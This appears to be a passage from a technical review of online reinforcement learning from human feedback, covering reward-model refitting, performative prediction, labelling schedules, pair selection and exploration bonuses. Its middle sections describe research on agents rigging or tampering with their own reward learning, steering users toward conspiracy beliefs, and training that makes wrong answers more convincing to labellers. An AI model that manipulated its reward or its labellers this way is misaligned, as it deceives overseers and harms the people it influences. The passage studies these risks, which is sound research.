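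Nobody knows $U$ outside a simulation, so a second version, called lookahead, estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If the update lowered a score from 8 to 7.4, lookahead treats the response as overrated and subtracts a multiple of 0.6. For comparisons, both versions replace $r-U$ with the error in the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the response to a reference response, and adjust the gradient term to match.

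The toy experiments used the version that has access to $U$. In the main experiment, the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space where the true reward formed a single peak. The reward model was a small network with two layers of 32 units, fitted to the latest 50 samples. Over 4,000 rounds, ordinary training approached the peak and then drifted away, while corrected training reached it. Five repeated runs gave the same result.

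But ordinary training also did well with 256 units per layer, or when the reward model kept all its earlier samples. The second result fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooling all comparisons worked best. Dropping the steering term therefore can't be the whole cause of collapse. If the reward model is accurate on every response, $\nabla_\phi \ell$ is zero, and so is the steering term. Collapse also requires a reward model that is too small, or has too little data, to become accurate.

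The language-model experiment started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight responses and trained on the one with the highest score. A simulated labeller then compared that response with a reference response to update the reward model. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the trained policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

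| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with true preferences, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction with true preferences, against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The version that won 63.2% used the simulated labeller's true preferences to correct all eight scores, while ordinary training used one label per prompt. The comparison therefore mixes the benefit of foresight with the benefit of having much more information about the labeller's preferences.

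Lookahead is the fairer test, and its lead is small. The paper's one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. All the training used a single random seed. The estimate worked quite well, getting the direction of the reward model's error right for 93% of candidate responses.

The labeller also complicates the result. It was a frozen copy of the starting model and preferred responses to which that model assigned high probability. Both corrections may therefore have kept the policy near its starting point, much as a KL penalty would. In some of the paper's examples, the policy corrected with true preferences declined to answer, such as when asked what percentage of the brain people use. The judge was instructed to penalise confident errors, which favours such caution. Foresight may still help, but 54.6% is weak evidence that it does.

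### Does the follower ever settle?

The derivation assumes timescale separation, meaning that the reward model is trained almost to convergence between policy updates. In the Llama experiment, both networks were updated once every four prompts, so the reward model had little chance to reach its best reply.

The derivation also assumes that the fitting loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount. There is then exactly one best reward model, and it changes smoothly with the policy. Neural network losses generally don't have this property. Gauthier and colleagues checked 81 points during a toy run and found a direction of downward curvature at every one. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix still left the steering direction almost unchanged, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical. This supports that simplification,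 but it provides little evidence on whether the average gradient can be replaced with a response's own, because the toy policy produces nearly the same response every time.

Work on performative prediction, in which predictions change what they predict, explains why curvature matters. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it expects to default, which makes default more likely. They study what happens when the bank keeps retraining its model on the results, and call a model performatively stable if this retraining leaves it unchanged.

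Let $\varepsilon$ be the most the data can shift per unit change in the model's parameters, $m$ the minimum curvature of the loss, and $s$ a limit on how quickly the loss's gradient can change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\varepsilon s/m$. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold. If it is 1 or more, retraining can cycle forever. Retraining can also cycle when $\varepsilon$ is tiny if the loss is not strongly convex.

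For a reward model, $\varepsilon$ depends on how much the policy changes when the model's scores change. A KL penalty makes the policy change more gradually, so a stronger penalty should help the loop settle.

Newer results need weaker assumptions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of online algorithms converges to stability regardless of how the data respond to the model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) allows data that change abruptly and requires only ordinary convexity, though neural reward models lack even that. The stable outcome in this second result may be a random mixture of models instead of a single one.

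A stable model isn't necessarily the best one either. In a simplified version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts heads with probability $0.5+\theta$, and the prediction affects the coin, which lands heads with probability $0.7+0.2\theta$. Retraining settles at $\theta = 0.25$, where the model predicts 75% and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. But squared error is lowest at $\theta = 0.33$, where the model predicts 83% and the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. The predictions there are less well calibrated, but the error is lower because the coin is more predictable.

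The gap can be much worse. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes problems in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss. The distinction between stable and optimal also applies when a policy changes its own environment. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods for that setting reached policies that were stable but not optimal. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the mixture approach to reinforcement learning.

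### Steering the reward towards what is easy

The coin model lowers its error by making its task easier. An agent that learns its own reward could do something similar. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, start from four premises:

1. The agent doesn't know its reward function and learns it from its history of actions and observations.
2. Its actions affect that history, so they can affect which reward function it learns.
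3. It maximises the reward given by whichever function it ends up with.
4. It knows, or has learned, how its actions affect the learning.

If one possible reward function is easier to satisfy than another, the agent can then gain by pushing the learning towards it. Formally, the agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h\mid\pi) \sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R(h),$$

where $h$ is a complete history, $R$ is a possible reward function, $P(R\mid h)$ is the probability that the learning process gives to $R$ after that history, and $R(h)$ is the reward that $R$ gives to it. The policy affects $V$ both by earning reward and by changing which function measures it.

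A learning process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows, and riggable otherwise. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the world fix the reward function and the agent's actions only help it learn those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. A child who should be a banker gets a reward of 10 for becoming one, and a child who should be a doctor gets a reward of 1 for becoming one. They built the example as a small grid in which the father is closer than the mother, each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and the mother's answer counts as correct. They then trained agents on it by trial and error.

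| What the parents would answer | Type of learning | Learned behaviour | Reward by the agent's count | Correct reward | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
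| Always the same, either career equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent makes a trip to get an answer it could have predicted, though going straight to the money would have earned more under both reward functions. In the second, asking would settle the goal on the less rewarding career, so the agent avoids learning. In the third, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, so asking the father doesn't favour banking on average. This learning is unriggable, but it can still produce the wrong goal.

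The first two premises fit a comparison loop fairly well. Armstrong and colleagues add that any learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The last two premises fit ordinary training poorly, because ordinary training maximises the current predicted reward. In the grid, the agent asked and earned reward in the same episode, so it could learn the connection by trial and error. In a comparison loop, training gives behaviour little or no credit for rewards that arise after the reward model is later refitted.

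### When foresight helps and when it harms

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan want to restore a connection that Armstrong and colleagues regard as dangerous. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) clarifies the disagreement with an example in which an agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Meeting the user corrects the mistake, but the agent can also reach the settings and change them itself.

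| What the agent maximises | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| All future reward, including reward after changes to the settings | Makes both objects rewarding and collects both |
| Current reward function, allowing for how changes would affect its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current reward function, as if it would never change | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the settings, and collects diamonds |

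Ordinary training resembles the last row because it treats the current reward model as permanent. Leaving out the steering term can then be seen as a safety feature. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that treats its current reward function as permanent has no reason to influence it, provided that the function can't affect the world and scores only the state of the world.

Whether the two positions conflict depends on how labels become rewards. Suppose the labels come from a fixed true reward, and the reward model has a freely adjustable constant and is fitted by minimising squared error. At the best fit, its errors on the policy's behaviour average zero, because otherwise changing the constant would reduce the squared error. The average predicted reward therefore equals the average true reward. The policy, as leader, can raise one only by raising the other, so anticipating how the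 reward model will be fitted is harmless and even useful.

Comparisons remove this guarantee because they determine only the differences between scores. For example, a reward model with a single parameter, $\phi$, might give $\phi$ to the policy's ordinary response, 0 to a reference response and $-\phi$ to a deliberately bad response. Labellers prefer the ordinary response to the reference 60% of the time, and prefer the bad response to the reference 1% of the time.

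| Share of bad responses | Fitted $\phi$ | Average predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.46 |

The policy has become worse, but its predicted reward has risen. Labellers reject the bad responses so consistently that training the reward model increases $\phi$, which raises the score of every ordinary response. The exact steering term therefore rewards the policy for producing bad responses. Starting from a policy that produces none, the effective reward is about 1.22 for a bad response and 0.41 for an ordinary one. A KL penalty would limit how far the policy shifts toward bad responses, but it wouldn't remove the incentive.

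The exact term can therefore reward a response for raising scores elsewhere. Gauthier and colleagues note that a response gets a bonus if producing it pushes the reward model towards overestimating that response's reward. In this example, their simplified correction instead lowers the bad response's score, because the reward model initially gives that response a 40% chance of beating the reference when the true figure is 1%.

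The conflict is real for the exact steering term, because an agent that follows it maximises its own future predicted reward, which is what Armstrong and colleagues warn about. The conflict mostly disappears for the simplified correction, which only moves scores towards the labeller's preferences. The simplified correction may be the better method because it doesn't reproduce the exact term.

Armstrong and colleagues propose using the reward that the agent would have learned if a fixed default policy had acted instead, so that the agent's real behaviour can't affect that reward. In a comparison loop, the closest equivalent is to collect all comparisons from the starting policy, but this is offline collection, which suffers from distribution shift.

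Everitt and colleagues describe another option, where the agent treats labels as evidence about a fixed but unknown true reward. This gives the agent a reason to make the labels more informative but not to bias them. However, the designer must specify in advance how the true reward produces labels, including labels that the agent has tampered with. An agent that values information might also get it in unwelcome ways, such as by interrogating the user.

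### When the labeller changes

All of this is simpler if labels come from a fixed true reward, which a simulated labeller guarantees but human labellers don't. If labellers prefer copied summaries, as Ziegler and colleagues' labellers did, a correction towards their preferences encourages copying. Lookahead has a similar weakness, because it adds reward to responses whose scores have just risen, whether or not the labels that raised them were sensible.

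People's preferences can also change in response to the agent. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give each state of a person's mind its own reward function. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would at first rate this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer who rates it at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the total reward for influencing him is zero after two steps and positive from the third. If Bob scores every step after he has become a believer, the total is positive from the first step.

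Carroll and colleagues consider RLHF closest to the second case, because labellers judge responses after reading them. This fits the experiments of Wen and colleagues, in which training made wrong answers more convincing. Ignoring future refits then offers no protection, because the same response both influences the labeller and earns the reward. Periodic retraining may not help either, because once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, his feedback will train the next reward model to favour them.

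Planning over a shorter period removes some incentives to influence people and creates others. An agent that plans only one step ahead can't carry out a ten-step plan to change someone's mind. But it may choose clickbait for the immediate reward, because it ignores the user's later loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, and each either rewarded undesirable influence in some cases or was too cautious to be practical.

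How much this matters depends on what the labeller sees and for how long. A contractor who spends four seconds on two clips of a hopping robot is unlikely to change their values as a result. The risk is greater for someone who rates long conversations on personal or political subjects.

### Incentives that training can reveal

An agent may learn to anticipate its influence on its future reward even if the training algorithm doesn't include such anticipation. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study learners that can do better by changing their own future data in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if the learner wouldn't discover it even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

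One of their tests is a game in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current round's reward but subtracts 1 from the next round's. The agents were trained to maximise only the current round's reward, so defecting was the intended behaviour. A simple learning algorithm almost always learned to defect.

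The next experiments added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each learner's own updates still didn't account for future reward, but selection favoured learners whose earlier moves had left them in a better position. Q-learning, another common algorithm, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs without this selection, because it wrongly attributed the benefit of having cooperated before to cooperating now.

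In a simulated news service, population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The simulation assumed that recommendations affect interests, so it shows only that selection can strengthen this effect.

If a developer runs the whole comparison loop many times and keeps the run with the highest predicted reward, they may favour runs whose early behaviour happened to produce a reward model that gives high scores. Judging the finished policies with new human comparisons would avoid this, but it could still favour policies that had learned to persuade labellers.

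Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating learners through copies of the environment, so that one learner's actions benefited another. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. Restarting the policy after each refit, as Wolf and colleagues did, separates behaviour from its later rewards in a similar way, because a new policy receives those rewards. Restarting can't separate a response from its reward when the response persuades the labeller on the spot.

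## When to ask for comparisons, and which pairs to show

The system's designers choose when to ask for comparisons and which pairs to show. When the number of labels is fixed, collecting more of them early gives the agent a usable reward model sooner but leaves fewer for checking the behaviour it ends up with.

### Two labelling schedules

Christiano and colleagues started with a large batch and then asked for labels at a falling rate. For the robots, a quarter of all comparisons came from an untrained policy. For Atari, the reward model made 200 passes over its first 500 comparisons before the agent began training. After $T$ million frames, the labelling rate was roughly proportional to $5/(T+5)$. In a run of 50 million frames, the share of the remaining labels that has arrived by then is

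$$\frac{\log(1+T/5)}{\log 11}.$$

This reaches one half at 11.6 million frames, or 23% of the run.

Ziegler and colleagues used a quadratic schedule for their language models. After a fraction $x$ of training, a share $1-(1-x)^2$ of the online labels should have arrived, so half are due by 29% of the way through training.

| Schedule | Labels in the first fifth of training | Labels by halfway | Labels in the last fifth |
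|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Atari, 2017 | 46% | 75% | 8% |
| Language models, 2019 | 36% | 75% | 4% |

The quadratic schedule also affects when the reward model changes, because Ziegler and colleagues spaced their 19 refits evenly by number of labels rather than training time. If those refits split the online labels into 20 equal portions, the first came after 2.5% of training and the last after 78%. The policy would then have trained on a single reward model for the final 22%, about 450,000 responses.

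Whether later labels help seems to depend on the task. With 5,000 labels in total, collecting them throughout training made no clear difference on the two style tasks. With 60,000 labels for summaries, people preferred the policy trained with online collection to the offline one about 65% of the time. However, these were single training runs, and the labellers tended to favour copied text, as described earlier.

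The exact shape of the schedule seems less important. Lee and colleagues tried constant, falling and rising rates with PEBBLE, keeping the total number of labels the same. The falling schedule doubled the size of the first batches and the rising one halved it, but neither gave a big gain over a constant rate in most tasks. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) presents a method that learns from ratings and collects more of them early. Combining this early schedule with a new rule for choosing clips improved the method slightly. PEBBLE and two related methods performed similarly or worse with the early schedule. PEBBLE may benefit less from early labels because its pre-training already makes the first clips varied.

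A constant rate can still neglect recent behaviour if the program draws pairs from everything the agent has ever done. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) works out the bias. Suppose a run produces $N$ trajectories, and labellers compare a few random pairs each time a new one arrives. The expected number of labels for a pair is then proportional to

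$$\frac{1}{m-1}-\frac{1}{N},$$

where $m$ is the position of the newer trajectory in the pair. With 100 trajectories, a pair whose newer member is the 10th gets about ten times as many labels as one whose newer member is the 50th, and about 1,000 times as many as one that includes the last. The paper adjusts the labelling rate to even this out. Because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of trajectories, even coverage requires more labels late in training, which is the opposite of the 2017 schedule. Drawing clips only from recent trajectories would be a simpler way to avoid neglecting them.

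### Labels that arrive late or in bursts

How much the policy has changed by the time a label arrives depends on the delay and on how fast the agent is learning.

Ziegler and colleagues kept at least 1,000 requests waiting so that labellers never ran out of work, but the queue delayed every label. Suppose 15,000 of the 60,000 summary labels came before training and the rest followed the quadratic schedule. A response that joined the queue at the start of training would get its label about 22,000 responses later, or 44 training batches. The delay would grow to about 45,000 responses halfway through training and 133,000 at 80%, because the queue empties more slowly as the labelling rate falls. The label would then affect the agent only after the next refit. To stop the agent getting further ahead, the program paused training whenever the labels fell behind schedule.

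The 2017 contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet and worked at uneven rates, so their labels followed the planned schedule only approximately. Progress on Hopper was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual timetable. At other times, contractors were ready to label but the server had run out of clips, so they had to wait a minute and refresh the page.

When people label in bursts, their labels can miss much of a run. An Atari run took about a day, and 5,000 labels took about five hours of work. If contractors did that work in five one-hour sessions, their labels would cover behaviour from only about a fifth of the run. In a four-hour gap between sessions, the agent would take more than eight million steps without new feedback. Three sessions would fill the buffer of 3,000 recent labels, so the reward model would be fitted to behaviour from three short periods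 of training.

Christiano and colleagues suspected that something like this had happened. In most of their games, human labels worked as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. They suggested that this might be due to mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and uneven labelling that concentrated labels in narrow parts of the game. They didn't measure how much each contributed.

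Faster labelling reduces the delay, but Ziegler and colleagues found that some of a poor labeller's answers could enter the reward model before anyone noticed the problem. They concluded that periodic collection was the better compromise, since the policy doesn't change while a batch is being labelled, so the answers can take much longer to come back.

### Choosing pairs by disagreement

Many pairs teach the reward model very little. If it already predicts correctly that a robot standing upright will beat one lying on its back, another label saying so hardly changes it. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for pairs on which several reward models disagreed:

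1. Train three reward models, each on its own random sample of the stored comparisons. Sampling with replacement means that some comparisons appear more than once in a sample and others not at all.
2. Draw ten times as many candidate pairs as the labellers will see.
3. Use each reward model to predict the probability that a labeller will prefer the first clip.
4. Show labellers the tenth of the pairs on which the predictions vary most.

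Three invented pairs show what the rule selects.

| Predicted chance that the first clip wins | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10%, 50%, 90% | 50% | 0.107 |
| 90%, 92%, 95% | 92% | 0.0004 |

The rule picks the pair with predictions of 10%, 50% and 90% because any answer will strongly contradict at least one model's prediction. A rule based only on how close the average is to 50% would rate the pair with three predictions of 50% just as highly. But that pair may be a real tie, and then the models would learn little from the label.

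To test the rule, Christiano and colleagues replaced it with random selection, using 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. On some tasks, random pairs worked better. They called their rule a crude approximation, and three models is a small number for estimating uncertainty. Disagreement also doesn't measure whether an answer would improve the agent. Christiano and colleagues suggested choosing pairs by the expected value of the information instead, but left this to future work. Asghari and colleagues later used a related method, information-directed exploration, with Google's Gemma language models.

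Selecting uncertain pairs did better in other tests. On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE learned better from pairs chosen by disagreement between reward models, or by the uncertainty of a single model, than from random ones, even though the uncertain pairs produced more ties. Choosing pairs to cover as many kinds of behaviour as possible was slower and no better than random selection.

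*LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from labellers with different preferences, gained only modestly from selecting the most uncertain pairs out of a pool ten times larger. The amount of behaviour in each clip mattered much more. Christiano and colleagues also found that longer clips were more useful than shorter ones, though less useful per frame. Because people needed some time to understand even a very short clip, they chose the shortest length at which viewing time began to grow in proportion to clip length.

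### Informative but irrelevant pairs

In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) suggest that clever selection often helps so little because of query-policy misalignment, a mismatch between the behaviour in the comparisons and the behaviour of the current policy. In their example, a robot is learning to pick up blocks, but the program asks a person about not harming humans because that question would improve the reward model most. The answer is valuable in general, but the robot still doesn't know how to grasp a block.

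Methods that keep all past experience can easily end up asking people to compare mostly old clips. After a million steps in trajectories of 1,000 steps each, the ten latest trajectories make up 1% of the buffer. If clips are drawn at random, only one pair in 10,000 consists of two clips from those ten trajectories. Selecting pairs by disagreement can make this worse, since the reward models' predictions may differ most on strange behaviour that the agent abandoned long ago.

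Hu and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an agent that had to cross a square to reach a goal. When PEBBLE chose clips at random or by disagreement, most showed places the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned much faster when the clips were all recent. The resulting reward differed from the true one but penalised detours more strictly, which suited an agent that needed to learn a straight path.

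Their full method, query-policy alignment (QPA), usually draws pairs at random from the ten latest trajectories. It also takes half of the critic's training data from recent experience and cuts each labelled clip into shorter ones to get more training examples. With an error-free simulated labeller, it clearly beat PEBBLE on all six walking and running tasks. Choosing recent clips helped by itself, but the full gain also required changing the critic's data. Performance fell when the researchers drew 20% or 50% of the pairs from the whole buffer in the hope of finding better behaviour there.

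Misalignment doesn't explain why disagreement hurt some tasks in 2017, because that system used on-policy methods, which, as Hu and colleagues point out, naturally take their clips from the current policy. The measure of disagreement itself was more likely the problem.

Recent clips also have a drawback, because they make the reward model accurate mainly around the current policy. On some tasks, QPA's agents learned very quickly at first and then stopped improving once the labels stopped. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* measured how well different reward models ranked the trajectories seen during training, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect agreement with the true reward.

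| Task | PEBBLE | QPA |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Cheetah | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid (standing) | 0.35 | 0.15 |

QPA's reward model was better on one task and worse on two, which could mean that it guides its own agent well without being accurate elsewhere. McKinney and colleagues' experiments suggest that such a reward model would be risky for training a new agent. Showing people recent clips therefore makes the most sense when labelling will continue and nobody plans to reuse the reward model.

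### Rewarding exploration

Selecting pairs can't help with behaviour that the agent never produces. If a language model gives the best answer to a prompt once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of two responses will almost never include it. An exploration bonus changes the training objective so that the model tries more unusual responses, which labellers can then compare.

Recent bonuses for language models mostly build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\rho(y\mid x)\big)$ as the reward for a response, where $\pi$ is the current policy, $\rho$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. A bonus can then act directly on the policy's probabilities.

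*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* shows why an earlier exploration bonus fails. The bonus was meant to raise the scores of untried responses by favouring reward functions under which the best possible policy would score highly. The paper proves that, with a KL penalty, this leads to the same policies as using no bonus, because adding a constant to every response's reward raises the best possible score without affecting any comparison or the policy. With several other penalties, the bonus pulls the policy towards responses that the reference policy already gives often. Practical versions of the earlier methods avoided the problem only because they used approximations.

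The paper's general exploratory bonus makes common responses less attractive. In its simplest form with a KL penalty, training adds a small multiple of

$$-\sum_y \rho(y\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$$

to the objective. If the reference policy gives three responses with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, raising the current policy's probability of the commonest one costs 90 times as much as raising that of the rarest by the same amount. In practice, the program applies the bonus only to responses that lost their comparison, so that it doesn't make the winners less likely.

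The paper proves that a family of such bonuses pushes the policy more strongly towards responses that are rarer under the reference policy. This guarantees the direction of exploration, but it doesn't show that rare responses are good or that training will need fewer labels.

Three rounds of training with a simulated labeller produced small gains on ordinary prompts. A separate experiment used 12,000 maths problems chosen because the starting model had failed to solve them in two attempts. A program checked the answers.

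| Test | DPO | DPO with one of three bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, win rate against the starting model | 78.4% | 79.7–81.0% |
| Llama 3, win rate against the starting model | 73.1% | 74.3–75.0% |
| OlympiadBench maths, solved within 16 attempts | 57.8% | 64.6–65.8% |
| AIME 2025 maths, solved within 16 attempts | 23.2% | 28.2–29.5% |

Gains were larger where correct answers were rare, as the theory would suggest. But counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds favours variety, so the maths results don't show that a typical answer improved as much. Results were stable when the bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth of the size of the main loss, but a larger bonus interfered with learning from the comparisons.

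A response can be rare under the reference policy even though labellers have already judged many like it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base their bonus on past comparisons instead. They represent each response by a list of 512 numbers computed from a language model's internal activity. For each pair, $\psi$ is the difference between the two lists, and the uncertainty is

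$$b = c\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{past pairs}}\psi\psi^\top.$$

Here $V$ records which kinds of difference past pairs have covered, $I$ is the identity matrix, $\lambda$ is a small starting value and $c$ sets the scale. Suppose that responses differ only in length and tone, $\lambda$ and $c$ are 1, and 99 past pairs differed by one unit of length. A new pair that differs by one unit of length has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1/100}$, or 0.1. A pair that differs by one unit of tone has an uncertainty of 1, which falls to 0.5 after three such comparisons.

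The practical version adds $\sigma(z+b)$ to the DPO objective for each stored pair, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry formula and $z$ is the DPO reward of one of the responses. Since $b$ is fixed for a stored pair, it affects training only through the slope of the curve, which is steepest at zero. Greater uncertainty, meaning a larger $b$, therefore strengthens the push towards a response that training has made much less probable, and weakens it for one that training has already made more probable. This fits the aim of not giving up too early on poorly covered responses. But the effect is usually tiny. In the main experiments, $b$ was typically about 0.02, which changes the push by at most 2%.

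Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, the total amount by which the agent's responses win less often than the best policy's would. Over $T$ rounds, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so running four times as many rounds halves the average regret per round. The proof covers the exact bonus but not the practical one, and it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the $d$ numbers representing a response.

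The exploration part of the bound is normally proportional to $d\sqrt{T}$. The paper presents $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ as an improvement when the pairs are diverse, where $\gamma$ is the least coverage that a round gives to any direction on average. However, the paper also assumes that $\psi$ has a length of at most 1, so the coverage of all $d$ directions adds up to at most 1 and $\gamma$ can't exceed $1/d$. The two expressions are equal when $\gamma = 1/d$, and the second is larger, and therefore a weaker bound, when $\gamma$ is smaller. Diversity therefore doesn't improve the guarantee, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

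The experiments compared the method with DPO and with two earlier bonuses, XPO and POPO. POPO's bonus has nearly the same form but leaves out $b$. These are the results after three rounds.

| Method | Win rate on prompts like those in training | AlpacaEval 2 score | Easy programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5% | 36.1 | 57.6% |
| XPO | 72.9% | 38.2 | 58.4% |
| POPO | 73.2% | 40.1 | 58.2% |
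| Zhang and colleagues | 74.1% | 41.6 | 62.5% |

The new method came first in all three columns. It beat DPO by 1.6 points in the first column and 5.5 in the second, but POPO also beat DPO, by 0.7 and 4.0 points. The new method's pairs covered the 512 directions more evenly than the other methods' pairs. Doubling the weight of the bonus lowered the win rate to 72.4%, about the same as DPO without any bonus. So there is reasonable evidence that a modest exploration bonus helps, but much weaker evidence that the improvement comes from measuring uncertainty from past comparisons.

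Zhang and colleagues' method worked best when both responses in a pair came from the current policy. The final average reward was 0.21 with these pairs, compared with −2.63 when each pair combined a response from the previous round's policy with one from the original model. The researchers think the mixed pairs were often too easy, since a partly trained policy usually gives better responses than the original model.

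## How many human comparisons the loop needs

Training an agent from comparisons takes labels from people, experience collected by the agent, and computation to run and train the networks. The loop saves labels by using more experience and computation.

In the 2017 Atari experiments, each agent played for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours at 15 steps per second. Labellers saw about 275,000 of those steps (0.55%) across 5,500 comparisons, or about five hours of video. The reward model scored the rest. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a run cost about $25 for computation and $36 for 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage. Paying someone at the same rate to watch all 900 hours would have cost about $6,700.

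"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" predicted diminishing returns from reducing the number of labels further, because labels already cost about as much as computation. That makes sense for two-second clips of Pong, but an expert may need many minutes to compare two long technical answers, and then labels are the main cost again.

A changing reward also wastes some of the agent's experience. The remedies described earlier are on-policy algorithms, which need more experience, and relabelling stored experience, which takes some computation.

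Restarting the agent after each refit is the most wasteful option. Asghari and colleagues tested periodic collection, in which both networks start again after every 25,600 labels and train on all the data so far. Eight periods require 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 periods' worth of training, 4.5 times as much as a single pass over the same labels. Halving the period length would raise this to 8.5 times.

A language model's experience is the responses it writes, so gathering more takes little besides computation. A physical robot has to gather experience in real time, so a method that saves labels by using much more experience may not be worth it.

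### The label counts from 2017

Christiano and colleagues compared their agents with agents that trained on the true reward. They also taught agents three new behaviours for which no true reward existed.

| Task | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 from people | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| The same robot tasks | 1,400 simulated | Slightly better than training on the true reward |
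| Seven Atari games | 5,500 from people | Substantial learning in most games |
| Hopper doing backflips | 900 from people | Flipped repeatedly and landed upright |
| Cheetah running on one leg | 800 from people | Moved forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 from people | Stayed almost exactly level for much of the time |

An agent can do better with a learned reward than with the true one. This may be because the reward model learned to reward behaviour that usually comes just before a high true reward, which gives the agent earlier feedback. In Enduro, an agent trained on the game's score rarely passed a car by chance. Labellers favoured any progress towards passing one, and the agent trained on their comparisons did better. Labellers helped the four-legged Ant robot in a similar way by preferring clips in which it stood upright.

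In two of the other games, Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 simulated labels were enough to match or nearly match the performance of training on the true reward. Agents in Space Invaders and Breakout improved a lot but never matched that performance. With human labels, the Qbert agent failed to finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

These counts are rough. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, and the researchers themselves labelled two of the robot tasks and all three new behaviours. On the robot tasks, human labels were between 50% and 100% as useful as simulated ones, except on Ant, where they were more useful.

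The tasks also had simple rewards. The true rewards for the robots were at most quadratic functions of quantities such as position and speed. A backflip is easy to recognise even though it's hard to perform. In the theoretical bounds that Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) derive in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, the number of labels depends on the complexity of the reward, not of the policy. Simple rewards are one reason why a few hundred labels can train a robot, while summarising articles took Ziegler and colleagues tens of thousands.

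### Why labels on recent behaviour can be worth more

Suppose a policy gives a good kind of response once in 1,000 attempts, and labellers compare 10,000 random pairs of its responses. After some training, the policy gives that kind of response once in 10 attempts, and labellers compare another 10,000 pairs.

| Expected number in 10,000 pairs | Good once in 1,000 | Good one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
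| Good responses | 20 | 2,000 |
| Pairs with one good and one ordinary response | 20 | 1,800 |
| Pairs with two good responses | 0.01 | 100 |

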